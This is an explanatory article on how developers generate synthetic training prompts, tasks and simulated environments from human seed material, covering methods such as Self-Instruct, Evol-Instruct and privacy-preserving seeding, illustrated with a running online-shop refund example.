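# Generating training data and environments with AI models, and how much human seed material is still needed

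## What seeds, generated tasks and environments are

Developers train language models on examples, and they increasingly have another language model write those examples, which are called synthetic data. A synthetic example may be a question, an answer, a long document or working software in which a model can practise a job. Developers usually give the writing model a few human-written examples and ask for many more like them. It is an open question how many human examples this process still needs, or whether it needs any.

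Much of the interest in generated data comes from the cost of human labour. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) point out that expert annotation is expensive and hard to scale, and that human feedback may carry little new information once a model is about as good as the people giving it. They list three ways for a model to acquire training data with less of that labour: it can filter existing text, act in an environment and record what happens, or generate new material. Lambert (2026) goes further in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers shape a model after its initial training, saying that the leading models need synthetic data to reach their best performance.

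### How a model learns from tasks

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. This gives the model a great deal of knowledge but doesn't train it to answer questions. In Lambert's example, a pretrained model asked for the capital of France may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy instead of answering.

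Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts paired with good answers, and it learns to predict the answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but only the answer's tokens count toward the loss, so the prompts matter mainly because they determine which answers the model is trained on.

In reinforcement learning the model receives a prompt with no answer attached. It makes several attempts, something scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that the better attempts become more likely. One common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). In the form that Wan and Chen (2026), in *LongZero*, use, attempt $i$ with score $r_i$ gets the weight

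$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over all attempts at the same prompt. Suppose the model tries a task eight times and succeeds twice, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets roughly +1.7 and each failure roughly −0.6. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every numerator is zero and the task teaches nothing.

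This is one reason why developers need so many tasks. As a model improves, its pass rate, the share of its attempts that succeed, rises, and tasks stop being useful for training. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI and heard that a model should succeed at a useful task at least 2 or 3% of the time, and that a developer might drop the task at around 70%. Many generated tasks can be unusable from the start. Wan and Chen had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write about 14,400 questions for itself and then try to answer them. It got 69% of them right on every attempt and 13% wrong on every attempt, which left about 18% to train on.

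Quantity without variety does not help much. Lambert advises that the best fine-tuning prompts resemble the tasks the model will later face, and people bring many kinds of tasks to a general assistant. He considers around a million prompts useful, with returns diminishing quickly after that. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for fine-tuning and only about 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, though developers have scaled up reinforcement learning a great deal since. Few organisations could have people write a million good prompts by hand, and a single human-built task for reinforcement learning often costs hundreds of dollars.

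### From one message to a simulated shop

Suppose an online shop wants a model to handle its refunds, and its logs contain this customer message: "the kettle I got from you leaks and I already threw the box out, can I get my money back". The developers could use the message as a **seed**, a piece of human or logged material that they give a model as a starting point for new examples. The model that writes the new examples is called the **generator**.

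The developers ask the generator for a hundred messages of this sort. Producing many prompts from a smaller set of seeds is called **expansion**, and Self-Instruct is the best-known early method for it. The results depend heavily on what the generator is allowed to change. If it must keep the structure and change only the product, all hundred messages will be about broken appliances with missing boxes, such as a toaster, a lamp or a hairdryer. If it can also change the situation, the messages could be about a coat in the wrong size, a double charge, a gift whose recipient has no receipt, or a refund requested after eleven months.

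Both approaches are in use. *CPU-ARC* (2026) describes a project that had a few thousand real requests, too few to fine-tune a language model reliably. Its developers prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to write variants of each request, three at a time, until they had about ten. Each variant kept the instructions word for word and changed only the content, such as the question or the data. A simple program removed fragments, and the same model wrote the answers in a second pass. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a looser method for search questions. The developers collect queries from open datasets and the web, and break each one down into its factual inputs, its constraints and the output it asks for. They then build new questions with the same structure, sometimes about recent topics. The kettle message would break down into an order record, a missing box and a decision about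 money, and the same structure fits a warranty claim on a bicycle.

A **task** is a prompt that sets a goal, together with a way of scoring the attempt. The shop's hundred messages are only prompts. For fine-tuning, the shop could just pair each message with a model reply. For reinforcement learning, it needs to know whether an attempt succeeded, and a reply that promises a refund doesn't show that the customer received one.

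So the developers build a simulated shop. It has a database of customers, orders and payments, a refund policy page, and a few tools the model can use to look up an order, issue a refund or send a message. The shop is the **environment**, the software world in which the model acts, including the tools, data and current state. Each of the hundred messages needs matching records in the database, such as one for a kettle bought twelve days ago for $38 and paid for by card. The generator can write those records too.

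The **grader** scores the attempt. Here it can be a short program that checks the database afterwards for one refund of $38, on the kettle's order, to the original card, with no other changes. For the customer who asks after eleven months, the right result under the shop's policy may be no refund. A grader can also be a language model that judges the attempt against a written rubric, which is useful for assessing the tone of a reply but less reliable for checking arithmetic.

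The environments sold to AI companies look much like this. Barber and Denain describe clones of Airbnb, Excel and a Bloomberg terminal, each with realistic data and a check on the final result. One clone may support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment more often has just one, because setting up a code repository is fairly cheap. They also warn that people use these terms loosely. In older reinforcement learning theory, the environment includes the scoring rule, and a task is just a starting state.

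### Three kinds of human information

The kettle message tells the shop some things and not others, and much disagreement about whether human data "matters" comes from running these together.

People can supply information about which tasks are worth posing. In the log, for example, customers throw the box away and then want their money back. A developer might not have thought of that, and a generator given the words "refund request" might rarely produce it.

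A task also needs a definition of *what counts as a correct result*, which the message does not include. Whether a customer without a box gets a refund depends on the shop's policy and on consumer law, so collecting more messages would not settle it. Somebody has to write or approve the rule.

The last is *how people behave*. This customer gave no order number or date, and didn't say which kettle. If the model asks, the customer may answer, get annoyed, send a photograph or stop replying. A full logged conversation shows more of this behaviour than a single message does. For the model to practise on such exchanges, the simulated shop needs a **user simulator**, a model that plays the customer.

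The usual notation for training data has symbols for only two of the three. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents a fine-tuning example as $(x, c^\star, y^\star)$: a query, a worked line of reasoning and a reference answer. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers drops the reasoning and keeps $(x, y^\star)$. The query $x$ reflects somebody's judgement of what is worth asking, and $y^\star$ sets the standard of correctness. The notation has no symbol for what the person does next, because a maths problem involves no further action from them.

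Research on doing without human data follows the same split. Wan and Chen distinguish work that removes the human answers from work that removes the human questions. The first kind takes a majority vote among the model's own attempts or uses the model's confidence as the score, and the second has the model propose its own questions. A method can succeed at either and still provide no information about how an irritated customer behaves.

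The three kinds can also come from different sources within one pipeline. In the Sage report, some search questions take their form from seed queries. The developers build others from a graph of related facts, which they check against evidence on the web, so the correctness of those questions does not depend on whoever wrote a query.

*Invent a Dataset* (Singh, Djurisic and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Adaption on its own data generator, contains a small illustration of missing behaviour. Several models were given a short description of a medical question-and-answer dataset, with no examples. The printed samples from five general-purpose models are all short, well-formed questions about how digoxin works, what class of drug dabigatran is, the warning signs of a heart attack and, in two cases, how doctors diagnose hypertension. They read like exam revision, and a frightened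 person writing at night would probably word them differently. This is very weak evidence, because there is only one sample per model and a vendor chose them.

### What "zero data" means

Several recent papers, including Absolute Zero and LongZero, report training models on "zero data". This nearly always means that the training adds no examples. The model has already been pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing.

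In Absolute Zero, a pretrained model proposes small programming puzzles and then solves them, while the Python interpreter runs the programs to determine the right answers. The only seed example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input, and they say the model could have started without it. But the main experiments began with Qwen2.5-7B and its coding variant, which had already learned to write programs from human text and code. The researchers also chose the three types of puzzle and wrote the prompts used to generate them. The experiment seems to have removed the human question set but kept most other human contributions.

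LongZero describes its method as working "without any external data", but it too uses some outside material. Its retrieval tasks copy the format of a public OpenAI benchmark and borrow a small set of writing formats and common nouns from it. A list of nouns is not a training set, but the task format reflects somebody's decision that finding the third of several near-identical poems in a long conversation is worth practising.

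Singh and colleagues use "zero data" for the case where a customer has a description of the dataset they want but no examples of it. They note that most synthetic data methods assume a pool of seed prompts or an existing dataset to improve. **Seed-free generation** works from a description or a blank template alone, though a person still wrote the description.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, come much nearer to a literal zero. They start two networks from random weights. One writes programs for a very simple computer, and the other learns to predict the output of those programs. Neither ever trains on human text, yet the predictor gets steadily better at predicting real text, images and music as the computation grows. To interpret this they split the usual formula for a model's prediction error $L$ so that it has two separate terms for data:

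$$L = E + f(N) + g(D_c) + h(D_u)$$

$N$ is the size of the model and $E$ is the error that no amount of training removes. Each of the other three terms is a constant divided by a power of the quantity in brackets, so it shrinks as that quantity grows. $D_u$ is the supply of universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, which is found in all kinds of data. $D_c$ is the supply of contingent information, the facts of one particular world. Programs can provide unlimited universal structure but not contingent information, which Cowsik and colleagues say must come from interaction with the world in question. They propose this split as an interpretation of their results and did not measure it directly, and their models are very small, with fewer than 25 million parameters. The distinction is still useful. For example, a shop's thirty-day limit on returns is contingent information, so a model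 cannot learn it from self-generated programs, however many it produces.

An ordinary generator falls between these extremes. Its pretraining text very likely included many complaints to shops, so it can write a plausible refund request without a seed. Removing the kettle message takes away information about this shop's customers, but not what the generator learned about customers in general.

### The question in testable form

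"Does a model need human data?" has no useful answer while the generator itself comes from human data. A narrower question does: with the generator, the budget and the checks held fixed, what changes when human seeds are added or removed? If $Q$ is the quality of the model that comes out of training, $G$ the generator, $b$ the budget, $K$ the checks and $S$ the set of seeds, the quantity of interest is

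$$\Delta = Q(G, b, K, S) - Q(G, b, K, \varnothing)$$

Published comparisons often fall short of this. The best 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model averaged 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests, against 48.6 for the strongest rival trained on human-curated problems. But the rival started from a different version of Qwen, trained on mathematics rather than code, and came from another team with its own training recipe. The result shows that a model can do very well without a human question set, but not what that set would have added to Absolute Zero.

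*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gets closer. It starts from R-Zero, a method in which one copy of a model sets problems for another, and shows the problem-setter some human examples. It also adds a filter that picks problems of middling difficulty from both the human and the generated ones. Human material therefore enters at two points, and a comparison with R-Zero alone can't separate its effect from that of the filter.

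"Budget" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the number of prompts the generator writes, the number that survive the checks, or the total computation. The choice affects the comparison whenever seeds change the share of prompts that survive. If seeded refund tasks pass the checks twice as often as unseeded ones, a comparison at equal computation includes that advantage, but one at equal numbers of accepted tasks leaves it out.

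Human data can also influence a model through decisions about the training run. Cowsik and colleagues never trained on real data, but they used prediction error on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, which they acknowledge is a limited leak.

The final test should deliberately include human data. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same model on medical datasets from different generators, with the same settings and number of samples, so that only the data differed. They tested the models on real medical queries, because a test set from one generator would have favoured the model trained on that generator's output. Their experiment varied the generator, not the seeds, but the same design can be used to test seeds. The shop would train one model with the kettle message and others like it, train another without them, and try both on next month's customers.

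## Choosing the human material to start from

The shop has to choose its seeds before it can run that comparison. A seed is most useful when it contains something the generator would not have written without it, and what it contains depends on its source. An expert who writes a task can also define the right result. Logged messages record what people asked for. Documents supply facts, and code supplies programming problems whose solutions a computer can test. Personas, topic lists and blank templates can also serve as seeds, though they don't record actual requests.

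### Tasks from paid experts

Experts are the most expensive source, and a developer pays them mostly for a reliable definition of success. For example, the shop's refund manager may know that a leaking kettle counts as faulty, so the missing box doesn't matter. A generator could easily get this wrong.

Expert-written collections are small because they are expensive to produce. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports 15,011 examples in Dolly, a public dataset with expert-written prompts, and more than a million conversations in its own collection of chatbot logs. Experts also write the tasks that occur to them, which may not be the ones customers bring. The legal side is fairly simple, since a contract can settle who owns the work and how the buyer may use it.

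However, paying a person doesn't guarantee that a person did the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media article, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which have more than ten thousand contractors. All three said the rules forbid them to use AI, and two said that people had lost their jobs for it. One shared a termination letter that questioned the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI. It is less clear how well Mercor can confirm this, because under the rules in one document, reviewers must judge the overall pattern of someone's work and can't use AI detection tools, which are considered unreliable. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing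 the worst answer on purpose.

A few anonymous accounts can't show how common this is, and much of the work Cox describes is reviewing and rating answers rather than writing prompts. Still, a bored contractor who has to write fifty refund requests has the same reason to ask a chatbot for them. If the shop's "human" seeds came from a chatbot, its experiment would probably underestimate how much human seeds add.

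### Logged conversations

Logs are cheap for a company that already runs a chatbot but hard for outsiders to get. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) explain that hosting a model is expensive and that the companies with the most conversations keep them private for competitive reasons. They set up a free website with 25 models, used several thousand hours on A100 chips, and attracted visitors with a public ranking of the models. Zhao and Ren's group offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for the transcripts. Each project released about a million conversations from just over 200,000 IP addresses.

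Free access affects who takes part and what they ask. Many LMSYS visitors came to test and compare models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes their conversations as evaluation sessions with many adversarial and explicit prompts. Zheng and colleagues grouped a sample of the prompts into 20 topics and found that most of the questions concerned coding and software. Two of the topics contained many near-copies of one template, which people may have submitted with scripts. In a sample of WildChat's English conversations, by contrast, 62% fell under "assisting or creative writing" and only 7% under coding. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) classed 43.5% of the story requests it extracted from WildChat as sexually explicit. According to *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024), WildChat's collection method favoured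 people who were comfortable with API-based interfaces.

Conversations that users publish themselves have roughly the opposite problem. *ShareChat* (2025), which presents a dataset built from public links, warns that people probably share the exchanges they consider appropriate or valuable. Over 70% of the dataset's conversations come from ChatGPT and less than 1% from Claude.

All of these collections also leave out people who don't use chatbots, and requests that users don't expect a chatbot to handle. A customer who assumes the shop's assistant can't issue refunds will phone instead, so refund requests will appear in the log less often than customers make them.

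The large AI companies have much bigger logs, and their privacy rules determine which conversations can become seeds. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company trains on people's ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but by default does not use content from its business, enterprise, education and healthcare versions. That default probably excludes a lot of the office work that developers want agents to learn. Under Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, the company trains on conversations only if the user agrees, and it excludes deleted conversations. It keeps data for five years for users who agree and 30 days for those who don't. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, xAI and Meta also collect chats and offer ways to opt out.

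Public logs have privacy problems. WildChat's users had to accept a data agreement and then confirm a second time, while LMSYS relied on the website's terms of use. Both teams tried to remove personal information, but WildChat's release includes scrambled internet addresses and browser details, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge could be used to link one person's conversations. WildChat's licence is less of an obstacle, since *WildFeedback* (2024) lists it as an open data licence that requires attribution.

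### How real requests differ from written ones

People often describe logged requests as short. Their lengths actually vary enormously, as the WildChat team's comparison of five datasets makes clear:

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Mean length (tokens) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 20 | 15 |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced contributors | 33 | 70 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a free website | 70 | 143 |
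| Dolly | Experts | 110 | 261 |
| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot | 296 | 1,609 |

Alpaca is the only one whose standard deviation is smaller than its mean, so its model-written prompts are fairly similar in length. WildChat has the highest mean, probably because some people paste in whole documents, but its typical message is short. *PromptPrint* (2026) took 20 prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users and found a median of 98 characters, about the length of the kettle message. Length also depends on the service. WildChat prompts are on average about ten times as long as those in *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of prompts to chatbots that can search the web. For a Danish search system, *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) reports a median of 5.5 words in real queries and 19 in queries written by GPT-5.2. Only 21% of the real queries were well-formed sentences.

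The more important difference may be what people leave out. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests to coding agents with the problem statements in two standard coding benchmarks. Of the real requests, 88% described the problem and added little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. The real requests were also mostly casual in tone (87%), while the benchmark tasks were mostly formal (94%).

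Kim and colleagues then tested which of these differences matter. They rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match real requests, keeping the underlying problems the same, and seven models solved 6.4 percentage points fewer of them on average. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate by 8 points, but including steps to reproduce the bug made no measurable difference. Casual wording had only small effects, which varied by model. If refunds work the same way, the kettle message is useful much more for its missing order number than for its run-on sentence or any spelling mistakes.

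Real requests are also spread less evenly across subjects than generated ones. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared questions a model generated from a set of documents with questions people gave in a survey. The generated questions covered the documents fairly evenly, while the real ones concentrated on a few pages. A system that returned the five most requested pages for every question scored 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the generated ones. Nearly half of the real questions needed live data or a refusal, whereas a question written from a document can always be answered from that document.

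However, some evidence suggests that individual model-written prompts can look almost as human as real ones. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), annotators compared a real prompt, a template-based prompt and a model-written prompt side by side and ranked how likely each was to have a human author. They ranked the real prompt first 39% of the time and the model-written one 36% of the time. This is compatible with the other results, because a prompt can look realistic on its own even if the whole set is unrealistic. For example, someone who reads one refund request can't tell that all the others in the set include an order number.

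*Seed-Coder* (2025), a paper on a family of coding models from ByteDance, describes an attempt to correct for this. The team had noticed that generated instructions tend to be complete and well structured, while real prompts are more casual and varied. They collected instructions in many styles from public datasets and blended randomly chosen pairs of styles to create new ones. The generator then reformatted its prompts to match styles drawn at random from this collection. The team also added code-related data from WildChat directly to the fine-tuning set of about three million examples.

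The WildChat data may have been the more useful addition, because real requests leave out information that a complete request can retain when it is restyled. This is only an inference from RealSWE, which tested how models respond to incomplete requests, not what they learn from training on them.

### Seeds from private records

Some of the most informative material is too sensitive to use directly, including medical notes, complaints to banks and the shop's own customer messages. In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, Ma and Rajtmajer (2026) propose a way to generate synthetic data from such records without copying them. They tested it on medical abstracts and on about 9,000 Reddit posts related to poverty and financial hardship.

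Their method first masks items such as phone numbers and email addresses. A summarising model then writes several abstract versions of each record, and the program gives each version a score between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the original. Before picking the highest score, it adds random noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

This is a standard tool of differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect a result. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowed probability of failure. For 9,000 posts, the paper's rule for $\delta$ gives a $\sigma$ of about 4.8 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 1.2 at $\varepsilon = 4$. The scores differ by at most 1, so at these settings the choice is close to random. The guarantee also covers only the choice among versions, so if every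 version mentions the same unusual illness, the chosen one will too.

A language model next writes variations on the chosen version, and then variations on those. One filter then deletes the outputs most similar to the private records. Another deletes outputs that a small model, trained on the first round of variations, predicts too confidently, since high confidence can be a sign of memorised text. A final pass masks personal details again.

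Ma and Rajtmajer measured privacy with membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was among the seeds. A score of 50% means the attacker is only guessing. With Phi-4 as the generator, three attacks on the Reddit data scored 54%, 51% and 50%. Against a rival method that rewrites each record separately, they scored 78%, 29% and 64%. Ma and Rajtmajer got these results with the noise switched off, so the protection came from the abstraction and the filters.

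This protection makes the output less useful as training data. A small model trained on it predicted the next word of real posts correctly 33.2% of the time, against 37.0% for the rival. The abstraction usually preserves the sentiment of a post but removes much of the original wording. The kettle message might become "a customer reports a faulty appliance, has no packaging and requests a refund", and the generator would have to guess how a customer would phrase that. Ma and Rajtmajer did not test whether an attacker could identify someone by combining many synthetic records and using rare details that recur in them.

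Ma and Rajtmajer also compared the seeded method with AUG-PE, which gives the generator only a broad description, such as a passage in the tone of somebody struggling with poverty, and then selects the outputs closest to the private records. With GPT-4o-mini and no noise, the seeded method reached 32.8% accuracy on the Reddit data, against 19.9% for AUG-PE. On the medical abstracts, the two were nearly equal, at 36.1% and 35.8%. Most of the Reddit posts were newer than the generator's training data, and Ma and Rajtmajer suggest that seeds help most when the generator is unfamiliar with the material. When they added the noise needed for strong formal privacy, however, AUG-PE was more accurate with both GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4.

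### Documents and code

Web documents are cheap and cover far more subjects than any team of experts could. But they are usually copyrighted, and free access to a page does not by itself give permission to reuse it. A document also doesn't show what a reader would want to ask about it.

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) take questions from people's queries and facts from human-written documents. They gathered about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines, forums and existing datasets, and after filtering turned about 18 million of them into templates by replacing specific details with labelled gaps. One template is a request for free apps that convert files from one format to another. A search model matches each document with suitable templates, and a small language model fills the gaps and builds the answer, at least 80% of which must come from the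 document. About half of the resulting questions derive from search queries, a quarter from Reddit, and only about 15% from the chat logs WildChat and LMSYS combined.

Patel and colleagues trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on the same number of tokens derived from the same source documents. The model trained on question-and-answer pairs based on real queries scored 31.7% on MixEval, a collection of questions from academic tests, while the one trained on the plain documents scored 17.8%. An earlier method, whose question generator was trained on academic datasets, reached 19.8%. Real queries may well explain much of the gap between the two methods, but the new method also filtered its output for quality and built its answers differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the queries.

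Code can also serve as a seed. *Magicoder* (2023) introduced OSS-Instruct, in which a program takes 1 to 15 consecutive lines from a file and prompts a language model to invent a coding problem inspired by them, along with a solution. A few lines that sort invoices by date might lead to a problem about overdue payments. *Magicoder* used 80,000 snippets, each from a different file, with 40,000 in Python and 5,000 in each of eight other languages. The files came from a collection of permissively licensed code, which reduces the legal risk but leaves out companies' private code.

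A code snippet shows little about the request behind it. Seed-Coder's developers therefore also used notebooks and discussions from the StackExchange forums, where people explain their code or ask for help with it. They also found that tidy code could be misleading. One example is a well-commented function that tests whether a temperature is both below 0 and above 1, which is impossible. An error like this matters less in a seed than in a training answer, because the generator writes its own solution, which can be tested.

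### How much the source text matters

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite web pages in new formats, such as tables, tutorials or maths problems, and varied the source, the prompt and the generator separately. In the main experiments, they mixed the rewritten text half and half with original web text, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens of the mixture, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

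| What they varied | Lowest score | Highest score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting prompt | 11.81 | 15.31 | 3.50 |
| Generator size (270 million to 27 billion parameters) | 13.80 | 15.31 | 1.51 |
| Generator family | 14.49 | 16.55 | 2.06 |
| Source text, with good web text mixed in | 12.99 | 14.77 | 1.78 |
| Source text, with the same text mixed in | 9.63 | 14.30 | 4.67 |

When the mixture included good original text, the choice of source text mattered about half as much as the prompt and roughly as much as the generator. Even low-quality pages were useful, as mixing rewritten versions of them with good web text scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for good web text alone. The last row has the widest range because the source text was used in training twice, once as seed material and once unchanged.

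In this experiment, the quality of the human text mattered more when the model trained on it directly than when a generator rewrote it first. The result may not extend to seeds for training an assistant. The benchmarks tested skills such as reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a model could do well on them without training on conversations with customers who forget their order numbers.

### Selecting seeds from a large pool

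A developer with millions of possible seeds still has to decide which ones to expand. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the Infinity Instruct Subject dataset, starts with about 7 million instructions from existing datasets. People wrote some of these seeds, and GPT-4 or ChatGPT generated others.

They had a language model tag each instruction with the knowledge and skills it required. After they merged similar tags and dropped those that appeared fewer than 100 times, 21,378 tags remained. They then selected instructions in four ways:

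- To find instructions that are hard to follow, they measured the prediction error of Llama-2-7B before and after a short round of fine-tuning, and kept the 50,000 instructions on which it fell least.
- For rare subjects, they kept every instruction with at least one tag that appeared fewer than 200 times, plus a random 30% of those with a tag that appeared 200 to 500 times.
- They kept instructions with more than four tags, on the grounds that these combine several skills.
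- They took 200,000 instructions on which the original model's error was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean.

This left about 1.2 million seeds. Under the rarity rule alone, a subject with 150 instructions keeps all of them, while one with 300 keeps only about 90. The rule may not help the very rarest subjects, since their tags had already been removed as noise. The rules based on prediction error are weak in another way, because a model also does badly on garbled text and wrong answers, and more training may not help with those.

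After fine-tuning on the finished dataset, Llama-3-8B scored 36.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a model judges answers, compared with 14.6 after fine-tuning on WildChat. But Du and colleagues had also made the seeds more complex and generated extra tasks to target a model's mistakes, so the scores do not show how much the selection contributed.

Selecting for rarity also has a drawback for the shop. It would keep the gift without a receipt and the refund request after eleven months, but discard most of the ordinary complaints about faulty appliances, so the selected cases would no longer show how often each problem occurs. The shop could count the complaints of each type in its log before selecting any, and use those counts later to decide how many tasks of each type to train on.

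## Expanding seeds into a large set of prompts

Suppose the shop has chosen 175 messages from its log and wants several thousand. It could take the obvious approach of showing the generator a few of them and asking for more, which is roughly how the best-known early method works. Later methods rewrite the examples, replace them with something else, or change which seeds the generator uses next.

### Self-Instruct

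In December 2022, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, described a procedure that starts from 175 tasks they and their labmates had written, each with an instruction and one worked example. Their generator was GPT-3, a pretrained model that could barely follow instructions. The steps are:

1. Put the 175 tasks in a pool. Draw eight instructions at random, six of them human-written and two that the generator wrote in earlier rounds.
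2. List these as Task 1 to Task 8 under a request to come up with a series of tasks, then write "Task 9:" and let the generator continue. Stop it when it reaches Task 16.
3. Ask the generator whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small fixed set of possible answers.
4. Have the generator write an input and an answer. For a classification task it picks the answer first and then writes an input to match. Otherwise it tends to favour one answer: for a task about detecting grammar errors, it usually wrote sentences that had none.
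5. Discard any new instruction whose wording is too close to one already in the pool, along with any that mentions images or graphs. Add the rest to the pool and repeat.

The similarity check in Self-Instruct catches repeated wording much better than repeated situations. It uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the texts have $m$ and $n$ words and the shared sequence has $k$, the usual score is $2k/(m+n)$, and Self-Instruct rejects anything that scores 0.7 or more. "Write a refund request for a broken kettle" and the same sentence with "toaster" in place of "kettle" share seven of their eight words and score 0.875, so the check rejects the second. "Ask for your money back on a toaster that stopped working" describes the same situation but scores only 0.21 against the kettle sentence, so it passes.

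The procedure produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for every seed, and 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples. The instruction made sense in 92% of cases, but the answer was acceptable in only 58%, and 54% had no faults. Fine-tuning on this material still raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, trained with private user data and human annotations, scored 40.8.

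However, the gains from more data nearly levelled off after about 16,000 generated instructions, as measured on 252 practical instructions that Wang and colleagues wrote as a second test. When they kept the prompts and had a better model rewrite the answers, the results improved by 10%.

These results are four years old, and a current generator would make far fewer mistakes. *REFINE-AF* (2025) describes a method that still starts from the same 175 seed tasks, using open models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The method's first phase took about 20 days to generate 15,000 instructions.

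### Counting contexts and counting tasks

A small seed set can look inexhaustible. The number of ways to choose six human-written tasks from 175 is

$$\binom{175}{6} = \frac{175 \times 174 \times 173 \times 172 \times 171 \times 170}{720} = 36{,}582{,}584{,}325$$

or about 37 billion different contexts for the generator. But this only counts inputs. Nothing in the formula depends on what the seeds contain or what the generator does with them. If all 175 seeds were the kettle message with a different appliance in each, the number would be the same. If the generator ignored its examples and always asked for a poem about autumn, 37 billion contexts would produce one task. Counting the order of the six examples as well would raise the total to 26 trillion without adding any information.

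The contexts also overlap heavily, since each seed appears in about 1.25 billion of them. Self-Instruct needed very few of these contexts. One request yields at most seven new instructions, so 52,445 instructions take at least 7,500 requests. Even if the filters had rejected nine out of ten instructions, Self-Instruct would have used only about one context in every 500,000.

The important number is how many outputs pass the filters. Suppose the shop generates two batches of 10,000 messages. The rejection rates below are invented for illustration.

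| Filter | Rejected, batch 1 | Left, batch 1 | Rejected, batch 2 | Left, batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments and broken formats | 5% | 9,500 | 5% | 9,500 |
| Wording too close to a message in the pool | 40% | 5,700 | 60% | 3,800 |
| Same situation in different words | 50% | 2,850 | 75% | 950 |

The second batch loses more because the filters also compare it with the 2,850 messages that survived the first. The shop gets 3,800 usable messages out of 20,000, and a third batch would probably add fewer than 950. The last filter has to compare meanings, which ROUGE-L can't do. New seeds help if they lower the last two rejection rates, which requires them to contain situations that the generator was not already producing.

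### Making prompts harder

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct in April 2023, partly because prompts that people write tend to be easy. The method takes one prompt at a time and picks one of six rewriting operations at random. Five of them deepen the prompt, and the sixth broadens the set by writing a new one. The shop's message about the leaking kettle might change like this:

| Operation | What the generator must do | Possible result |
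|---|---|---|
| Add constraints | Add one requirement | The customer needs the money before Friday |
| Deepen | Widen or deepen the question | The customer also asks why the shop wants the box |
| Make concrete | Replace general terms with specific ones | The customer names the model and says it leaks at the spout |
| Add reasoning steps | Require several steps to reach the answer | The customer paid half with a voucher and asks what they will get back |
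| Complicate the input | Include data such as a table or code | The customer pastes in the order confirmation |
| Broaden | Write a rarer prompt in the same domain, of similar length and difficulty | The manufacturer has recalled a kettle that the customer gave away |

The deepening prompts ask for a version that is only "a bit harder" and limit the rewrite to 10 or 20 extra words, because a dataset full of extremely complex prompts could make the trained model worse at everything else. The same model then answers the new prompt, and the program discards the rewrite if it detects one of four failures:

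- ChatGPT judges the new prompt equivalent to the old one.
- The answer is under 80 words and contains "sorry", which suggests that the model couldn't cope.
- The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words.
- The new prompt contains phrases copied from the rewriting instructions, such as "rewritten prompt".

After a failure, the original prompt goes back into the pool for another try in the next round.

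The team started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, which were generated from 175 human-written seeds, and had about 250,000 after four rounds of rewriting. If every rewrite had passed, the total would have been 260,000 including the originals, so the checks rejected only about 5% of the rewrites. That low rejection rate isn't strong evidence of quality, because the first check compares each rewrite only with its own original. A rewritten kettle message and a rewritten toaster message could become nearly identical and both still pass it.

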